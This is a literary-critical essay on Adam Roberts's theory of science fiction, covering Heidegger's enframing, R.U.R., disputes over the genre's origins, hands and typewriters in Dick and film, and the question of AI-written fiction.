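Roberts takes part of his thinking about technology from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used the word *Gestell*, translated as "enframing", for a way of seeing in which everything appears as a resource waiting to be ordered into use. In Heidegger's example, a power station on the Rhine turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Even as scenery, the river is now something for the holiday trade to sell. Heidegger objects less to the machinery than to the way this outlook drives out all others, especially *poiesis*, the "bringing forth" that he associates with craftsmen and poets.

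In *Is SF handwritten?*, an essay mostly about hands, Roberts (2009) points out that if technology is hostile to poetry, SF is a contradiction in terms, because it is a poetics of technology. He does not accept this conclusion. Later in the essay he says that SF enframes "the ways in which thinking happens", and he adds in a note that the *History* makes more or less this argument, but works it out more deliberately "against the Heideggerian grain".

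The phrase probably refers to Roberts's view of technology, which is more hopeful than Heidegger's. Both tell a similar story, in which a practical, material way of seeing the world pushes aside an older one that found meaning in things. Heidegger considers this a danger. Roberts thinks the older way survives in SF, where a spaceship or a robot can be an object of wonder as well as equipment. He also uses "enframing" more generously than Heidegger, crediting SF with a kind that draws readers into thought rather than closing off ways of thinking.

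Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", shows the process Heidegger feared being applied to people. The word comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, and SF Encyclopedia notes that Čapek's robots are organic rather than metal. A scientist called old Rossum tries to make a man in order to prove that God is unnecessary. His nephew, an engineer with no interest in God, simplifies the design by leaving out whatever a worker doesn't need, such as the ability to enjoy a walk or play the violin. The result is a person seen purely as a supply of labour, just as the Rhine becomes a supply of power.

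The ending is closer to Roberts's account. The robots have killed everyone except one old builder, and they do not know how to reproduce. Two of them fall in love, each offers to die for the other, and the builder sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek does not explain how this change happens, so a play that began with a materialist's experiment ends with something close to a miracle.

### Rival dates and hostile reviews

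Roberts admitted that by 2016 the thesis had "persuaded few scholars in the field", and granted that this might be because it was wrong. Other critics prefer later starting points. Brian Aldiss chose *Frankenstein* (1818), Thomas Disch chose Edgar Allan Poe, and Patrick Parrinder chose Wells and Verne. Delany sees little reason to go back much before 1926, when he says the magazine editor Hugo Gernsback coined the term. He argues that Kepler or Cyrano could not have made sense of the sentences in a modern SF story, and he calls the long family trees for the genre "pedagogic snobbery".

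Roberts replies that Henry Moore would probably have baffled the ancient Greek sculptor Phidias, yet both were sculptors. The comparison assumes what he has to prove. People can agree that both men made sculptures because they can see the carved stone, whereas Roberts and Delany disagree about whether Kepler and a modern novelist were making the same kind of thing. If SF is a way of reading, as Delany thinks, it could not have existed before anyone knew how to read that way.

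Roberts also suspects that critics choose late dates because they don't enjoy the early books. This may be true of some, but Aldiss had a better reason, that scientific thinking did not reach the general public until the nineteenth century. Smits expects readers to resist the thesis because seventeenth-century science looks so unlike ours. Roberts's first chapter answers more directly that the word "scientist" dates only from the 1830s and that the habit of opposing science to art grew up in the same period, so historians who start there mistake a Victorian division for a natural one.

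Dan Hartland, who reviewed the first edition for Strange Horizons, thought that Roberts stated the religious division boldly in the preface and then spent the rest of the book retreating from it. He believed Roberts needed someone to blame for the missing thousand years and chose the Catholic Church. Hartland also complained that Roberts had collected many kinds of fantastic story without showing that they influenced one another. He wrote that there could be no tradition unless Kepler knew the work of Lucian, the second-century Greek author of a comic voyage to the Moon. Kepler did know it, as he says in his notes to *Somnium* that he read Lucian to improve his Greek. Hartland's other example is stronger, since nothing suggests that George Chesney had voyages to the Moon in mind when he wrote *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), about a German invasion of England.

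Parrinder was friendlier, although he is one of the critics whose dates Roberts rejects. In *Roberts, Adam, The History of Science Fiction*, written for the British Society for Literature and Science, he called the framework "distinctly controversial" but "none the worse for that", because it had led to original readings of so many books. But he asked why the missing centuries contained nothing from Arabic, Chinese, Indian or Persian literature. This matters because a gap in European SF would not be a gap in SF as a whole if people elsewhere were writing it.

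The two reviewers also differ on which side of the thesis is rationalist. Hartland takes it to be the Protestant side, while the BSLS reviewer writes of "Catholic rationalism and Protestant empiricism". If two careful readers can differ on this, the categories are probably too loose to explain much.

John Clute, a co-editor of *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, reviewed the first edition for *Interzone* in 2006. Roberts later thanked him for a "rigorously critical" review that helped with the second edition. In his encyclopedia entry on Roberts, Clute calls the argument about 1600 the heart of the book and the most interesting thing in it. He adds that Roberts cares more about journeys through space than about the future, and so treats nineteenth-century SF as a continuation of what came before. This matters for machines because factories filled with them in the nineteenth century.

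At a round table in the SF journal Foundation (2020), the critic Paul Kincaid denied that SF has a starting point. He thinks themes and devices accumulated slowly until they became a genre, at some moment nobody can identify. Roberts compared SF with cinema, which took decades to become important, though no historian of film would leave out the Lumière brothers. Kincaid agreed, but said that SF had many roots and that it was a mistake to look for only one.

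### If the date is wrong

If Kincaid or Aldiss is right, readers could still test the claim that machines do a priest's work in SF against the stories, and *Metropolis* and "Reason" would support it whatever happened in 1600. But Roberts would lose his explanation. He believes the religious quarrels of the seventeenth century shaped SF's "DNA", so that writers who have never thought about transubstantiation still repeat the pattern. That inheritance is much harder to defend if the genre began in 1818 or 1926.

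Jim Clarke offers another explanation in *Science Fiction and Catholicism* (2019), which Rhodri Davies reviewed in the same issue of *Foundation*. Clarke dates SF to the late nineteenth century, when science became a profession, and argues that the genre partly defined itself against an imaginary Catholicism that was superstitious and hostile to reason. He traces this caricature to Anglican pamphlets of the Restoration. On his account, machines and priests meet so often in SF because writers wanted an opponent for science and the Church was a familiar one.

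Clarke pays particular attention to robot saints and popes. In Anthony Boucher's "The Quest for St Aquin" (1951), a perfectly logical robot deduces that God exists, and in Robert Silverberg's "Good News from the Vatican" (1971), the cardinals elect a robot pope. Clarke connects the rise of such stories partly with the liberal mood around the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, and their decline with the more conservative papacy of John Paul II. Boucher's story appeared a decade too early to fit this explanation, and he was a devout Catholic with no need of an imaginary enemy. Still, Clarke's explanation is easier to check than a pattern inherited over three centuries, because it relies on events in the writers' own lifetimes.

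Roberts has since described the genre's origin more broadly. At the Foundation round table he tied the rise of SF to capitalism, which he called a "Protestant-inflected" trading culture, and used this to explain why the United States produced so much SF in the twentieth century. This version better accounts for the many fictional robots that have nothing priestly about them. The robot in Asimov's "Robbie" (1940) looks after a little girl, and nobody goes to it for access to a higher power. The girl's mother wants to get rid of it, and her father points out what it cost.

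## From mechanical hands to machine writing

Heidegger disliked the typewriter for much the same reason he disliked the power station on the Rhine. Roberts takes up this complaint in *Is SF handwritten?*, which he wrote for a special issue of *Writing Technologies* on Heidegger and writing. Mary Shelley and H. G. Wells wrote by hand and most of their successors typed, but Roberts is asking whether a genre so absorbed in machines can be the work of the hand in the way that Heidegger thought all real thinking was.

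### The hand and the typewriter

In *What Is Called Thinking?* (1951–52), Heidegger says the hand sets human beings apart. Apes have organs that grasp, but a human hand also points and makes signs. He regards thinking itself as a kind of handiwork. A cabinetmaker's thinking takes place in working the wood, rather than being finished beforehand.

Roberts reads Heidegger alongside the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's essay "Heidegger's Hand" (1987), which plays on the shared root of "monster" and "demonstrate". The Latin *monstrum* meant an omen. A two-headed calf was a monster because it carried a message from the gods. The human hand is monstrous both as a freak of nature and as the thing that points. Roberts adds the example of Godzilla, a frightening beast that also draws attention to American nuclear tests.

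Roberts thinks Heidegger is probably wrong about apes, and cites Koko, the gorilla who learned signs from Francine Patterson. How far Koko's signing amounted to language is still disputed. Roberts then drops the matter, but it affects his argument, because if Heidegger misplaced the line between people and apes, he may also have misplaced the one between people and machines.

Heidegger holds that the hand makes the word visible through handwriting. In his view, the typewriter tears writing away from the hand and reduces the word to a means of transport, useful for commerce. It also hides the writer's handwriting, and with it the writer's character, so that "in typewriting, all men resemble each other".

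Roberts replies that readers think of SF as something that reaches them through technology from the start. Its typical author is Philip K. Dick at the typewriter, himself a "writing machine", a literal translation of the French for typewriter. Dick could type 120 words a minute, and told his third wife that "the words come out of my hands, not my brain". Roberts says that SF writers by default work fast and impersonally for a market, and individual quirks of style disappear. Heidegger would call this degradation, but Roberts sees in it the same fascination with machines that fills the stories.

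Dick's remark is awkward evidence for this. He gives the credit to his hands and not to the typewriter, which is nearly what Heidegger says about the cabinetmaker, so typing does not seem to have torn Dick's writing from his hand at all. He is also a strange choice to represent uniformity, since readers can often recognise his failing realities and harassed salesmen within a few pages. A forgotten pulp writer would have served better. (The essay gives the wife's name as Jane. She was Anne, and Jane was Dick's twin sister, who died in infancy.)

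### Artificial hands

Roberts also notices how often hands are injured or replaced in SF stories. At the start of Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), Paul Atreides has to keep his hand in a box while he feels the flesh burn away. The test is supposed to show whether he is a human or an animal, which is the question Heidegger asks. Paul passes, and his hand comes out unmarked. Roberts finds it ironic that Paul, now certified as human, is the real monster of the trilogy and will remake the galaxy.

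In *Star Wars* the replacement hand is a machine. Darth Vader cuts off Luke Skywalker's right hand in *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980) and reveals that he is Luke's father, and Luke gets a robotic hand that looks just like a real one. In *Return of the Jedi* (1983) Luke cuts off Vader's hand in turn, sees that it was mechanical too, and switches off his lightsaber. Luke already knew that Vader was his father, but Roberts says he now recognises that they are monstrous in the same way. The mechanical hand connects them, although it ought to make Vader seem alien.

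Roberts also says that nobody refers to Luke's artificial hand between the two fights. In fact, a shot damages it early in *Return of the Jedi*, and Luke covers it with a black glove, which he looks at before he spares Vader. This helps the argument, because it shows the film-makers prepared the comparison. But it also suggests that Luke feels dread as well as sympathy, because he sees what he will become if he goes on fighting.

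Only Luke's hand is mechanical, but Dick's *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch* (1965) treats being a robot as a condition that can spread to anyone. Eldritch, an industrialist, comes back from another star with a new drug and perhaps with something alien inside him. He has metal teeth, artificial eyes and a robotic right hand, and people who take the drug begin to see these marks on others and on themselves. Roberts points out that a palmer was a pilgrim and that stigmata are the wounds of Christ, which appear on the palms. When the main character, Barney Mayerson, finds that his own right hand has turned to metal, Dick describes it as "infinitely superior to the original one".

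Roberts sees Stanley Kubrick's *Dr Strangelove* (1964), whose title character's hand gives the Nazi salute against his will, as an influence on Eldritch. He could have gone back further, to *Metropolis*, where Rotwang loses a hand while building his robot and wears an artificial one.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), Arnold Schwarzenegger's character cuts the skin from its hand to convince two doubtful people that it is a machine. It is a monster in the old sense of the word, something that demonstrates. The scene suits Roberts's argument even better than he says, because one of the two, the engineer Miles Dyson, has been studying a metal hand left over from the first Terminator and knows at once what he is looking at. The film also reverses Luke's case, since the metal is original and the human skin is added.

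Roberts takes the last part of his argument from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. In *Technics and Time* (1994), Stiegler follows the idea that walking upright freed the hands for tools and the hands in turn freed the mouth for speech, so that language and technology have a common origin. If so, humans have always had prostheses. Roberts concludes that SF is the language of prostheses, and that the hand it shows us contains "its impossible, monstrous robotic other". His books mostly treat the robot as someone for humans to meet, whereas this essay treats it as already part of them.

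Not all his examples support that conclusion. E.T.'s glowing finger, Spock's nerve pinch and the far-future human in Greg Bear's *City at the End of Time* (2008), whose sixth finger ends in a cluster of six smaller ones, are all strange, but none of these hands is robotic. They support only the weaker claim that SF writers use hands to signal otherness. Roberts also uses an uncomfortable example, Hoppy Harrington in Dick's *Dr Bloodmoney* (1965), who has flippers instead of arms because of the drug thalidomide. Roberts calls his lack of hands "monstrous". He has explained that he means the word partly in its old sense, but a reader with a similar body could fairly object, and ten years later Roberts was describing SF as hospitality to the marginal.

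### Roberts on AI

Roberts does not discuss writing by computers in the 2009 essay, so applying the essay to AI is an inference. He joined the public debate about AI in November 2023, almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, as one of twelve contributors to *'It is a beast that needs to be tamed'* (2023), a *Guardian* feature by Evaristo, Winterson and colleagues. The novelists and poets in it considered both the threats and the possibilities of the technology. Another contributor, Stephen Marche, had published *Death of an Author* that spring, a short murder mystery he produced mainly by directing language models.

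Such books were curiosities at the time, but the argument has since moved to literary prizes. In *Error Message*, Smith writes about the scandal over Commonwealth Prize winners, published by the magazine *Granta*, who had allegedly used AI. Smith welcomes that the discussion has moved from what machines might one day write to what they have written and why people reward it.

Beyond the *Guardian* feature, statements by Roberts on machine writing are hard to find. His recent fiction offers more material, though a novelist's invented worlds are poor evidence of his opinions. *Lake of Darkness* (2024) is set in a distant future where, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, AIs run the galaxy and human enterprises have become fandoms. Walton (2025), in *Lake of Darkness x Nexus of Joy*, writes that most people in this society no longer read, and deal with texts by talking and listening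 to AIs. Heidegger feared that the typewriter would come between the hand and the word, and in this society the hand has no part in writing. Walton calls the society an ambiguous utopia, and jokes that when SF authors imagine a better world, readers tend to treat it as a dystopian warning.

A computer appears as a character in *Lad and the Devil*, a story Roberts (2026) posted on his Substack on 11 September. Sheri Hazard finds herself in a dark wood, where an elegant man in a green suit explains that the trees are computer hardware in disguise. He is the computer, and his name is Count Peter, a joke humans once made because it sounds like "computer". He wants her to tell him a story.

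In Sheri's tale, Lad and the Devil build a bridge in a single night, and the first soul to cross it will belong to the Devil. Lad throws a bone over the bridge and his dog runs after it. Many old legends about devils and bridges end here, with the Devil cheated and left with an animal. Sheri's Devil answers that there is "no soul in a dog", and the bargain stands. Lad meets his wife in the middle of the bridge to stop her crossing. As they embrace, a badly laid slate falls out, and the bridge is incomplete at dawn. They fall into the river, and Sheri lets her listener decide whether they end up in hell or in a new and brighter country.

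The Devil's answer is a good small example of the knight's move that Roberts looks for in SF, since it follows from the wording of the bargain but is still surprising. Roberts has warned critics against decoding stories, though other details here invite it. The Devil does nearly all the work and can imitate Lad's voice, much as a language model can, and the thrown bone recalls *2001*. More plainly, a computer that runs a million such places asks somebody else for a story, but this does not show that Roberts believes computers cannot make up their own.

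### A literal writing machine

If SF was always partly machine-made, fiction by AI might be less of a break than it appears. Roberts describes default SF as fast, impersonal, uniform and commercial, and many people say the same about AI prose. Language models learn from an enormous stock of existing writing, much as SF authors draw on Broderick's mega-text. Roberts draws on it openly in his story collection *Adam Robots*, whose title turns the author into a machine. *Adam Robots by Adam Roberts* (2014), a review of the collection, quotes his wish to write something in every sub-genre of SF, though the reviewer sees this as reinvention rather than box-ticking.

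Typing also prepared the way for AI, as Heidegger partly foresaw when he said that it concealed the writer's script. In *Palmer Eldritch*, a character who suspects an impostor tells Barney, "Ask to see both his hands". Prize judges reading typed stories cannot make that check, and this was already true long before language models existed.

But this argument uses the word "machine" for tools that do two different jobs. Dick's typewriter printed the letters he struck, and he did all of what Jakobson calls selecting and combining. A language model does both. It calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far, then picks one and repeats the process. Since typewriters never chose words, a century of using them does not make this a small change.

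Roberts's definition of SF describes the change better than his essay on hands does. "Dick as writing machine" is a comparison, and a language model is the same comparison turned into an object, like the simulated office in *The Matrix*. But a hack writer, however mechanically he or she worked, was still a person. Daniela Rus and Joanna Scott, guest editors of the fall 2026 issue of *Dædalus*, included an AI-generated story under the name of an invented author. A program also wrote the author's biography. D'Ammassa (2026) responded critically in *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*.

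A program built to predict likely words could still produce the leap, a turn that nobody expects, because likely words can add up to an unlikely event. "The stars were going out" describes an extraordinary event in ordinary English. Making a model's choices more random is also easy, but that alone would not satisfy Roberts, because the leap has to come "not arbitrarily, but poetically", to quote *Represent the world without reproducing it*. A model would have to find a turn that readers don't foresee but accept once they have seen it. This is hard for people too, and nothing about prediction rules it out.

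Rus and Scott, whom D'Ammassa quotes, grant that AI can imitate "even surprise" but insist that "generation is not imagination". Roberts could not easily borrow this distinction. His test is whether the reader is carried away, and the "prestige" of a conjuring trick does not depend on what the conjuror feels. A machine-written story that had the effect of Clarke's last line would pass. To exclude it, Roberts would need a further rule about authors. Heidegger's claim that thinking needs a hand would provide one, but Roberts wrote his essay to show how much SF gets from machines in spite of Heidegger.

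So the demand for a leap counts against dull stories by people as well as machines, including much of the pulp that Roberts calls default SF. Repetition is a more serious problem for AI, because surprises wear out, as the robot did. If millions of people write with the same few models, and those models tend to produce the same surprises, readers will learn to expect them. Heidegger complained that typing made everyone's pages look alike, and in that case the plots would be alike too. The *Granta* affair does not settle the matter, because even if the allegations are true, the writer may have thought of the turn that the judges admired.
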